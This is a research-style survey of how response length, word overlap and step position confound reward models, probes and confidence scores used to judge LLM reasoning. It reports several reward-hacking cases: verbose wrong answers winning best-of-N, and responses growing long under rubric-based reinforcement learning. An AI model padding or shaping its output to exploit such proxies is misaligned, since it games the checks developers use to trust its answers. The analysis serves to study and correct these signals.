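# Length, word overlap and step position as confounds in learned signals of reasoning correctness

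## Correctness signals and how a surface feature can imitate them

Large language models usually tackle a hard problem by writing out reasoning steps and then an answer. Many of these solutions contain mistakes, and most developers lack the time to check each one by hand. They rely instead on correctness signals, which are scores, learned or computed from a model's output or internal states, that predict whether the reasoning or the answer is correct. These scores can also track surface features such as length, word overlap and step position, which a short script can measure without judging the reasoning. Wrong solutions may be longer than right ones or share fewer words with a reference solution, and mistakes may cluster late in a solution. A surface feature that correlates with both the signal and the correctness of the response is a confound, and it can make a signal look informative even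 if the signal does not track reasoning at all.

### Four kinds of signal

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole response. Its input is the problem and the complete solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe two common ways to train one. Where each training solution carries a right-or-wrong mark, developers train the model as a classifier, and its output is the probability that the solution is correct. Where the training data consist of pairs, with a preferred response $\tau^+$ and a rejected response $\tau^-$ to the same problem $p$, they minimise the loss

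$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(p,\tau^+) - R(p,\tau^-)\big),$$

in which $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin. If the preferred response gets 2.1 and the rejected one 1.4, the margin is 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ is about 0.67. The loss depends on nothing but the margin. Any feature that widens the margin on most training pairs will lower the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with reasoning.

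A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, taking in the problem and all the steps so far. Its training labels belong to steps. Human annotators can mark each step as valid or invalid, or a program can sample many continuations from a step and count how many reach the right answer. These labels do not mean the same thing, as Liu and colleagues point out, because a logically valid step need not raise the chance of a correct final answer. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, describe a usual way of getting a number out of such a model. They take its raw scores $l_+$ and $l_-$ for a "correct" token and an "incorrect" token and compute

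$$r = \frac{e^{l_+}}{e^{l_+} + e^{l_-}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The lowest step score then serves as the score of the whole solution. Researchers use the word verifier for any learned model that scores candidate solutions, by response or by step.

A probe is a small classifier that takes in a language model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or word fragment). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut long reasoning traces into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer. A second language model compared each answer with the true one and marked it right or wrong. The researchers trained a small network as a probe to predict this mark from the last-layer hidden state at the end of the chunk. In many cases a linear classifier was enough. When they used the probe's score to decide when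 to stop reasoning, the model wrote up to 24% fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

Confidence scores generally need no correctness labels. They come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, from the agreement among several sampled answers, or from asking the model how sure it is. The simplest is the log-probability of the response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compares many others, including average entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

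Developers use all these scores in similar ways. In best-of-N, they sample N responses to a question and return the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the score as the reward that the model is trained to increase. For monitoring, *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) proposes using probes, which take little compute, to decide when to re-run a solution or send it to a person.

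### Labels and measures

A signal is only as good as the correctness labels used to train or test it, which mark each response right or wrong. In mathematics, researchers usually label a response by checking its final answer against a key. Elsewhere the label comes from a person, a judge model (another language model that grades the response), or a measure of similarity to a reference text, such as ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences. Similarity scores vary by degree, so evaluators must choose a cut-off above which a response counts as correct. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found published cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the same ROUGE variant.

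The standard measure of a signal is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means that the signal is informative but tends to score incorrect items higher.

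Researchers use correlation, slope and explained variance to describe how a signal changes with a surface feature. Suppose four responses of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens get scores of 2, 4, 3 and 5. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, is 0.8. The regression slope is the rate at which the best-fitting straight line rises, here 0.8 points per 100 tokens. The explained variance, or R squared, is the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. With a single feature, it equals the correlation squared, here 0.64. For a language model of protein sequences, *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model* (2025) reports that the log-likelihood fell by about 1.96 for each unit of sequence length, and that length explained roughly 75% of its variance.

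### How a surface feature gets in

A surface feature can enter a signal through the label, through the data, or through the score's own formula.

If a grader's judgments depend on response length, so do the labels. Santilli and colleagues showed that grading errors unrelated to a signal add noise and pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring one signal over another, but errors that depend on the same feature as the signal bias the result. In their question-answering tests, response length competed well with real confidence scores when the labels were based on word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a judge model provided them.

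Answer matching mostly prevents this, which is why Althoubi (2026) relies on it in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. But Althoubi's grader still marked a multiple-choice response wrong if it could not map the answer to an option, and such responses were systematically longer. A tight limit on response length can distort the labels much more. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, re-ran a test on 600 grade-school maths problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could parse were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit were marked wrong because of the limit rather than faulty reasoning.

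Human raters can also introduce length as a confound. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that longer responses tend to receive higher ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings is therefore likely to learn to favor longer responses.

Even with perfect labels, correct and incorrect examples can differ in more than their correctness. If wrong solutions in the training set are longer on average, a classifier can lower its loss by estimating length. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) name trace length, the form of the answer and problem difficulty as variables that predict the label without hidden states. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on two models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking,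 reached 0.78 and 0.77. These results do not prove that the probe used the same features, but it performed only slightly better than the classifier that did.

Step position can also imitate a correctness signal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain than with later ones. A probe could therefore reach a high AUROC by detecting a state's position in the chain and predicting the success rate for that position.

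A scoring formula can introduce a length confound without any training data. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which can be above 0, so adding a token can never raise it. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a log-probability of about −1.05 and a 100-token answer about −10.5. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) observes that this decline happens whether or not the response is correct. Process reward models have a similar problem when the lowest step score is used as the score for the whole solution, because adding a step can lower that score but never raise it.

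Averaging a score over tokens only partly corrects for length. Braun and colleagues gave a model 24 short factual questions, kept each question and answer fixed, and inserted a counting sequence (1, 2, 3 and so on) of up to 20,000 tokens between them. This padding should not affect the model's certainty about, for example, the colour of snow. Summed scores grew with the padding because every filler token added a term. Averaged scores drifted towards the value of the filler, which is easy to predict. A score from the first generated token alone hardly changed.

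### Confound, cause or consequence

A correlation between length and error does not say why they go together. Several arrangements of cause and effect would produce one:

- hard question → longer response, and hard question → wrong answer
- missing step → shorter response, and missing step → wrong answer
- longer response → token limit reached → no final answer → wrong answer
- early mistake → failed checks and fresh attempts → longer response

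Length is a confound when a hard question causes both a longer response and a wrong answer. Trimming the response would not make the question easier, and a signal that follows length has learned about the question rather than the reasoning. A missing step also has two effects, a shorter response and a wrong answer, but it is the very flaw the signal should detect, so shortness is evidence of that flaw. When a response runs into a token limit, its length causes it to be marked wrong, though a larger budget would prevent this. Extra length can also be a consequence of error, as when an early mistake makes the response longer.

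Removing length from the signal is right when length is a proxy for difficulty and the signal isn't meant to measure difficulty, but when length reflects a real flaw, removing it discards information about correctness. Correlation and R squared can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires either an experiment that changes only length or a comparison of several responses to the same question.

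*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the contents of a response into factors that determine the true reward and factors that do not. It puts length in the second group and aims for a reward that does not depend on it. Zheng and colleagues draw a similar graph for process reward models, with a wanted path (step → correctness → score) and an unwanted one (step → length → score). Their experiments support the unwanted path. When they lengthened reasoning steps by duplication or wordy rewriting while keeping the meaning, the scores consistently rose. But they concede that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, which is the missing-step case.

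*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) subtracts the part of a confidence score that length predicts, but it also models how answer quality varies with length, so as to keep the dependence that reflects real quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) has the narrower aim of making the reward independent of length when correctness is held fixed. This seems the easiest of the targets to defend, since it does not assume that length is uninformative.

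A signal that only recognises hard questions can help decide which answers a person should check, but it cannot choose among best-of-N candidates, because they all answer the same question. In Kirin's results on a synthetic logic task, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted the eventual outcome with an AUROC of 0.758. On a further set of questions, token confidence together with simple facts about the question predicted about as well, so much of the probe's success may have come from recognising difficulty. The probe still scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect answer to the same question 74% of the time, though this figure rests on only 73 pairs.

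### Why it matters in practice

A signal that follows length can pass a correctness benchmark if the correct answers happen to be long. Fein and colleagues prepared three answers to each of a set of grade-school maths questions: a correct one averaging about 171 words, an incorrect one averaging about 184, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging about 477. An older reward model did no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect answers when their lengths were similar, but it preferred the correct answer at a high rate when that answer was verbose. Several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, instead marked down correct answers for being wordy.

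The same signal may then fail on other datasets. In Althoubi's experiments, response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one mathematics benchmark, but it transferred worst of the signals tested. Learned signals also transfer poorly. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models still perform poorly on unfamiliar domains, difficulty levels and solution formats. One of Zhang and colleagues' probes scored 0.82 on the maths dataset it was trained on but 0.56 on a set of logic puzzles. They suspect that a difference between the domains caused the drop, but they did not test whether surface features did.

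Selection and training make this problem worse because both favour responses that score highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a best-of-N case where a long response full of mathematical steps scored in the 99.8th percentile of reward despite its wrong answer. Drawing more samples makes such responses easier to find. Reinforcement learning also changes the model itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a model rewarded using a rubric, a checklist of things a good response should contain. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length had almost no relation to whether responses satisfied items that required something to be absent. The evidence is correlational, and the paper does not claim that the rubric caused the growth.

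## How response length relates to being correct

Language models' wrong answers tend to be longer than their right ones. Braun and colleagues found this on all four benchmarks they examined. When they pooled the responses of three models, the median wrong response was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one. The lengths still overlapped a good deal, so many long responses were right.

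Such a gap may come only from differences in difficulty between questions, or it may also appear among several answers to the same question.

### Across questions and within one question

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times, always in 200 tokens, and gets nine answers right. It answers a hard question ten times, always in 2,000 tokens, and gets two right. Now score every answer by its shortness. There are 11 correct answers and 9 incorrect ones, which makes 99 pairs. In 72 pairs a correct answer to the easy question meets an incorrect answer to the hard one, and the correct answer is shorter. In 2 pairs the correct answer is the longer one. The remaining 25 pairs match two answers to the same question, which have equal lengths and count as half:

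$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{72 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 25}{99} \approx 0.85.$$

Within each question, every pair of answers ties on length, so the AUROC is 0.5. A developer who saw only the pooled figure would think shortness was a good verifier, but picking the shortest of ten answers would do no better than picking at random. Pooling can even hide the opposite relation. If every correct answer were one token longer than the incorrect answers to the same question, shortness would have an AUROC of 0 within each question but 0.73 when pooled.

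Pooling responses from several models can also create a link between length and correctness. On TriviaQA, Braun and colleagues found a second peak in the distribution of response lengths because some models usually write more than others. If the model that writes less is also more accurate, shorter responses will be correct more often in the pooled data, even if length doesn't predict correctness within either model.

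In real data, much of the relation between length and correctness can come from difficulty. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers per question from two small reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thinking before they answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. The correlation between length and accuracy was −0.68 for one model and −0.72 for the other. On grade-school problems it was −0.53 and −0.16.

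They then looked only at questions that a model got right all ten times. One of the two models, DeepScaler, wrote an average of 1,691 tokens for MATH problems that both models always solved, but 2,833 for those that it always solved and the other model did not. So length rose with difficulty even when every answer was correct. This pattern did not hold consistently for problems that a model never solved. Answers to problems that both models always failed were sometimes shorter than answers to problems that only one always failed.

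### Several answers to the same question

Sampling many answers to each question holds its difficulty fixed. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, took 20 answers per question from four reasoning models. The questions came from three maths contests with 30 problems each and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. For each question they compared the answer with the shortest thinking chain, the answer with the longest, and one drawn at random. These are the accuracies on the maths problems, in per cent:

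| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

The longest chain did worse than a random one for every model on every benchmark, by 12 to 19 points on the maths average. The shortest chain beat a random one in only 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations. For every model except LN-Super-49B, its lead on the maths average was 2 to 5 points, and one problem in a 30-problem contest is worth 3.3 points. The evidence that very long chains do badly is therefore much stronger than the evidence that very short ones do well.

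Su and colleagues found the same tendency when they sorted the ten answers to each question from shortest to longest and computed the accuracy at each rank. The shortest answers were the most accurate in one of the four combinations of model and dataset, the second-shortest in two, and the fourth-shortest in one. Accuracy then fell towards the longest answers. On these problems a model could evidently write too little as well as too much, though the best length was always near the short end of its range.

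Comparing extremes or ranks leaves open how strong the relation is across all the answers. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, estimated this for ten reasoning models, with 16 traces per question on 300 maths problems and the GPQA-Diamond questions. A trace is the text of a model's thinking. For trace $i$ of question $q$, with length $L_{qi}$ and correctness $c_{qi}$ (1 or 0), they subtracted the question's own averages,

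$$\tilde L_{qi} = L_{qi} - \bar L_q, \qquad \tilde c_{qi} = c_{qi} - \bar c_q,$$

and correlated what was left. They dropped questions that a model always or never solved, since these hold no information about which traces succeed. In the invented example above, the subtraction would turn every length into zero and the apparent effect would vanish. As a check they also fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each question its own baseline and estimates the effect of length on top of it. Wherever the correlation was statistically significant, the regression agreed on its direction.

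For most of the models, shorter traces were associated with higher accuracy on both datasets. This relation was most consistent on the harder maths problems. On the easier ones, results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces. However, the 16 traces generally came from four sampling temperatures. Temperature sets how random a model's word choices are, and it could affect both length and accuracy, even among traces for the same question.

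Feng and colleagues suspected that length was a proxy for something else. They had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turn each trace into a graph of its steps and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the number of these steps divided by the total, so a trace with 20 steps, 5 of them in abandoned attempts, has a fraction of 0.25. A higher fraction went with lower accuracy for all ten models on both datasets, while greater length did not do so in every case.

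An experiment supports the idea that failed attempts make later reasoning worse. The researchers cut off wrong traces after a failed branch and let the model continue eight times from there. They compared these continuations with ones produced after deleting the branch or replacing it with a short summary. For DeepSeek R1, deleting the last failed branch raised the share of correct continuations from 9.7% to 23.8%. Deletion and summary both shorten the text, but they did not always help equally. For GPT-oss 120B at the first failed branch, deletion raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.4%, but a summary raised it only to 29.5%. This suggests that the content of a failed attempt misleads the model, beyond any effect of its length. If so, length is largely a symptom of earlier mistakes.

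Very hard multiple-choice questions are an exception. Hassid and colleagues split the questions into thirds by how often each model solved them. In the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, right answers were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models. R1-32B, for example, averaged 8,300 thinking tokens when right and 7,800 when wrong. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason, since a model that guesses has no reason to use fewer tokens when the guess is right.

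### Length alone as a correctness signal

Althoubi measured how well token count alone predicts whether a response is correct. Eight open-weight models each answered 1,171 questions eight times, which gave 74,944 responses. The questions came from three open-ended mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). Responses were labeled correct or incorrect by answer matching.

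Predicting correctness from shortness gave AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, depending on the model and benchmark, and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. These figures pool answers to different questions, so they include the effect of any link between length and question difficulty. They do not show how well length would rank eight answers to the same problem.

Multiple choice also limits what any signal can achieve. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its accuracy is then $a = K + (1-K)c$, which gives $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$. A perfect signal could rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could not tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives the resulting upper limit:

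$$\text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the four-option GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, excluding responses that matched no option. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 18% of the answers, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no signal of correctness could have an AUROC above 0.735. An AUROC of 0.6 or 0.7 on such a benchmark is therefore less poor than it looks. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the limit was 0.98 or higher for every model, so guessing cannot explain the weak length results there.

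Length also predicted correctness less well outside its home dataset. Althoubi treated MATH-500 as the home dataset and compared it with the other four benchmarks pooled. The AUROC of length fell for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. For six of them this was the largest fall among the four signals compared, and for the other two it was within 0.003 of the largest.

Length was less closely related to correctness in the other datasets than in MATH-500. The drop in AUROC did not happen because something learned on MATH-500 failed to transfer, since a token count has no parameters to fit and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Nearly three-quarters of the questions in the pool were multiple choice, the format where length predicts correctness worst, so the drop reflects a change of format as well as subject.

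A fixed cut-off would also fail to account for differences in length between benchmarks. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode averaged about 5,300 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,100 on AIME. A rule that flagged every answer above 10,000 tokens would flag an AIME answer of average length, even though 72% of the model's AIME answers were right.

### Unfinished and unreadable answers

A token limit links length to error by itself, because a response that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that ran into the limit, and let $A$ be the AUROC of shortness when the remaining wrong answers are compared with the right ones. If every right answer finished below the limit, it was shorter than every cut-off answer, so

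$$\text{AUROC} = f + (1-f)\,A.$$

If length did not predict whether the finished answers were correct, $A$ would be 0.5. With 30% of the wrong answers cut off, the overall AUROC would still be 0.65.

Such shares occur in Althoubi's experiments, where the limit was 32,768 tokens and the four reasoning models reached it in 7.9% to 11.4% of their responses to AIME, a hard maths contest. Calculated from the published rates, responses with no answer make up 25% to 35% of these models' responses marked wrong. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of responses reached the limit, and the same formula, with $A$ at 0.5, gives at most about 0.57, far below the measured range of 0.838 to 0.929. Truncation can therefore explain a good part of a length effect on AIME but very little of the one on MATH-500.

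The token limit matters more in the study of length ranks, where Su and colleagues stopped sampling at about 8,000 tokens and the average wrong answer on MATH was already over 6,000 tokens long. They name the limit as one possible reason why accuracy dropped among the longest answers. Hassid and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and excluded every unfinished chain, because such chains often loop endlessly. Truncation therefore cannot explain why their longest chains did so badly.

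Althoubi points out that multiple-choice responses the grader could not map to an option also raise the apparent AUROC of length, which makes the losses outside MATH-500 look smaller than they are. These responses came mainly from the two Gemma-3 models, which sometimes returned a computed value instead of an option letter. This happened in 7.0% of the 12B model's responses on GPQA-Diamond and 5.0% on MMLU-Pro, where the correlation between a response's length and the grader's failure to map it was 0.475.

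Excluding unfinished and unreadable responses from the AUROC and reporting their number avoids the problem. Little is lost, because a developer doesn't need a correctness signal to see that a response hit the length limit or contains no usable answer.

### Does training for reasoning create the signal?

Researchers disagree about why response length is related to correctness. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) attribute the relation to reasoning post-training, the stage in which developers train a finished language model further on long worked solutions or reward it for correct answers. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with four reasoning models built from it, on ten datasets with three different prompts.

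Response length was a poor guide to correctness in the original model. In the reasoning models, it came within two or three points (on a scale of 100) of verbalised confidence, which is how sure a model says it is when asked. For OpenThinker2, one of the reasoning models, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, ranging from 0.616 on a broad set of graduate-level questions to 0.810 on TriviaQA.

Devic and colleagues tested two other explanations. One involves GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same question and rewards the better ones. GRPO divides each response's contribution to training by its length, so a long wrong response gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, and a short right response gets a stronger reward per token than a long one. This could teach a model to write longer responses when it is wrong. To test this, they trained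 a 7B model with GRPO and also with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the rise doesn't depend on the division. The average gains are small, though on TriviaQA the AUROC rose from 0.538 to 0.683 with the variant.

The other possible explanation for the link between length and correctness is difficulty. On 10,000 maths questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level, so the rated level does not fully explain the link. Difficulty may still contribute, because questions in the same level can differ in how hard a particular model finds them. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's ratings are only one possible measure of difficulty.

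Althoubi's results do not fit the claim that the signal appears only after reasoning training. On MATH-500, the average AUROC of length was 0.872 for four models in reasoning mode and 0.878 for four without it. The highest value was 0.929, for Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning post-training. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the relation, and reported that the prediction failed.

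Althoubi suggests that answer format explains the conflicting results. Althoubi describes the ten datasets in the earlier study as knowledge and multiple-choice questions, on which response length barely varies. In open-ended competition mathematics, easy problems need a few lines and hard ones need pages, so length can follow difficulty without any special training.

This explains why the figures for mathematics are higher, but it does not settle the argument. Some of the ten datasets have free-response questions, and OpenThinker2's best result came from one of them. More importantly, Devic and colleagues used the same questions to compare models before and after training, so a difference in format cannot explain why the AUROC rose.

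Comparing thinking modes in Althoubi's two Qwen3 models doesn't test the effect of training either, because each model uses the same weights, and so the same post-training, with thinking on or off. Switching thinking on raised the AUROC of length slightly, from 0.838 to 0.868 in the 8B model and from 0.854 to 0.865 in the 32B model.

The two sets of results are compatible if each supports a narrower claim. On competition mathematics, length seems to be informative even without reasoning post-training, provided Althoubi's description of Gemma-3 is right. On knowledge questions, where length starts out as a weak signal, such training appears to strengthen it. A direct test would run models from before and after post-training on both kinds of question. It would also have to include more than one model family, since all the models in the earlier study derive from Qwen.

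### When length is worth using

Response length takes no extra work to collect and needs no change to the prompt. It can be used with any model whose reasoning is visible, even when the developer hides the token probabilities. Devic and colleagues recommend it as a standard baseline for these reasons. They also found that length adds information beyond a model's stated confidence. Among OpenThinker2's answers with the same stated confidence, those with shorter traces were still more often correct.

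To combine the two, they rescaled each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and added them, with shorter responses scoring higher on length. The sum required no correctness labels and was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

When the aim is to decide which answers a person should check, pooled AUROC is the right measure, and the 0.85 in the invented example would be a strong result. Controlling for difficulty would remove most of what makes the signal useful.

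Devic and colleagues conclude that length predicts correctness largely because it follows the model's uncertainty. They looked at "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" at which the model's next word is especially uncertain. In two reasoning models, the median correlation across datasets between trace length and the number of these tokens was well above 0.8. For OpenThinker2, counting the 50 most uncertain tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, almost the same as length. Althoubi argues the reverse, that counts of hedging words predict correctness because they follow length.

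The relation can weaken or reverse on other tasks. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most models did slightly better with longer traces when extracting causes and effects from a passage. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of its responses with the shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. The correlations were below 0.2 and were statistically significant for only two models. A plausible reason is that a passage with many causal links takes longer to work through, and a model that stops early misses some of them.

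*SELFDOUBT*, which proposes a signal based on how often a model follows its doubts with checks, likewise calls trace length inconsistent across models. Devic and colleagues found that length was less informative on questions their models rarely got right. A developer would therefore have to measure the direction and strength of the relation between length and correctness for each model and task before relying on length.

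### Choosing the shortest answer

The within-question results suggest returning the shortest answer as a very simple form of best-of-N. Hassid and colleagues turned this into a method that also saves computation. The model starts $k$ answers in parallel, and the program stops them all once the first $m$ thinking traces are complete. It then picks the final answer by majority vote among those $m$.

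With $m = 1$, the method beat an ordinary majority vote over all $k$ answers when $k$ was small, but for three of the four models the ordinary vote overtook it as $k$ grew. With $m = 3$, it beat the ordinary vote for nearly all models and sample sizes, and it took less time. Using three short answers seems safer than using one, which fits the finding that the shortest answer is not always the best.

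Feng and colleagues tested ways to select one answer from 64 candidates per question. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME contest, picking the shortest trace beat a random pick for most models but not for GPT-oss 120B. Picking the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction beat a random pick for every model, by roughly 5 to 13 points. This method takes more computation because another model has to read each trace and draw its graph.

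Althoubi found that weighting votes by confidence signals did not significantly improve on a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. Six of the methods each used one signal, such as trace length, to give answers with better scores more weight, and a seventh combined all six signals. The weighted vote gave the same result as the plain one 98.5% of the time.

This is consistent with the gains from stopping early, because weighting keeps every answer in the vote and usually leaves the majority answer unchanged, while stopping early removes the long answers. Althoubi notes that the test does not cover methods that filter answers this way.

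If short answers are more often right, training a model to write less might make it more accurate, but the evidence is modest. Hassid and colleagues built three training sets from the same 1,000 questions, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten sampled chains for each question. A 32B model trained on the shortest chains scored 57.9% on the maths contests, against 56.3% with random chains and 56.0% with the longest.

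Su and colleagues trained their models to prefer the shorter of two answers, whether or not it was correct. Responses became 30% to 60% shorter, and accuracy fluctuated without a large decline. Much of what the models had been writing was evidently unnecessary. But if length itself had caused most of the errors, cuts of this size should have clearly raised accuracy.

The shortest-answer rule is also a useful baseline for more elaborate selectors, because much of the success of a length-dependent score may come from favoring short answers. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes small random changes to a model's weights, measures each token's uncertainty under these changes, and sums these uncertainties over the response. Like other summed scores, the total grows with length, and if uncertainty per token were constant, ranking by the total would be the same as ranking by length.

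On MATH-500, with a 1B Llama model, this TokUR score reached an AUROC of 0.806, against 0.718 for the best of the other methods compared. Token count is the natural baseline for checking how much of that lead comes from length. In Althoubi's experiments, length alone reached at least 0.838 on the same benchmark, though with larger models. When TokUR's scores were instead used to combine 16 answers to each question, the best version reached 28.3% accuracy, against 26.4% for ordinary log-likelihood.

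## Word overlap with a reference solution

Answer matching needs a short final answer that a program can recognise. When a question has no such answer, as many don't, evaluators often compare the response with a reference text, an answer or worked solution they know to be right. The more words the two share, the more likely the response is to count as correct. This comparison can make correctness labels correlate with length even when longer answers are no worse. Some developers also learn rewards from expert solutions, and these rewards may favour text that merely resembles an expert's.

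### How overlap measures work

Take a reference of $m$ words and a response of $n$ words that have $c$ words in common. Precision, $P = c/n$, is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference. Recall, $R = c/m$, is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response. Unigram F1 (a unigram is a single word) is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{m+n}.$$

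Unigram F1 ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have an F1 of 1.0. ROUGE-L replaces $c$ with the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, possibly with other words in between. For these two sentences that series is one word long, so the ROUGE-L F1 is 1/3.

Both kinds of F1 penalise length. If a 10-word answer repeats a 10-word reference exactly, its precision, recall and F1 are all 1.0. If a 40-word answer contains the same 10 words in the same order and adds 30 words of accurate explanation, its recall is still 1.0, but its precision is 0.25 and its F1 is 20/50, or 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.5, which Santilli and colleagues found in several published evaluations, the grader marks this correct answer wrong. In general, an answer that contains the whole reference passes a cut-off $t$ only if

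$$n \le m\left(\frac{2}{t}-1\right).$$

For a 10-word reference, that allows at most 30 words at a cut-off of 0.5 and 56 words at 0.3.

F1 can also be too high for a wrong answer. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has an F1 of 0.83 against the reference "The capital of Australia is Canberra", because the two sentences share five of their six words and differ only in the city they name.

ROUGE-L recall avoids the length penalty because $n$ does not appear in its formula. However, a response can inflate its recall score by listing several candidate answers, one of which may be right.

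These measures date from a time when researchers trained and tested systems on the same dataset, so the systems learned to match the references in style and length. A general-purpose model that answers without examples has its own style, so a mismatch in wording is weaker evidence of a mistake.

### How grading errors change the AUROC

Santilli and colleagues prove that a grader's mistakes bias a comparison between signals only if the mistakes are related to one of the signals. They show this by counting pairs of answers.

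Let $A$ be the signal's true AUROC. Let $p$ be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $q$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. The measured AUROC comes from pairs of one answer marked correct and one marked wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the signal, each pair belongs to one of four cases:

| Answer marked correct is really | Answer marked wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the signal ranks the answer marked correct higher |
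|---|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | $pq$ | $A$ |
| correct | correct | $p(1-q)$ | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | $(1-p)q$ | 0.5 |
| wrong | correct | $(1-p)(1-q)$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and collecting terms gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (A-0.5)(p+q-1).$$

The mistakes shrink the distance between each signal's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.9, the factor is 0.8, so a signal with a true AUROC of 0.8 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with 0.7 has 0.66. The better signal still scores higher, apart from sampling noise, as long as $p+q$ is greater than 1.

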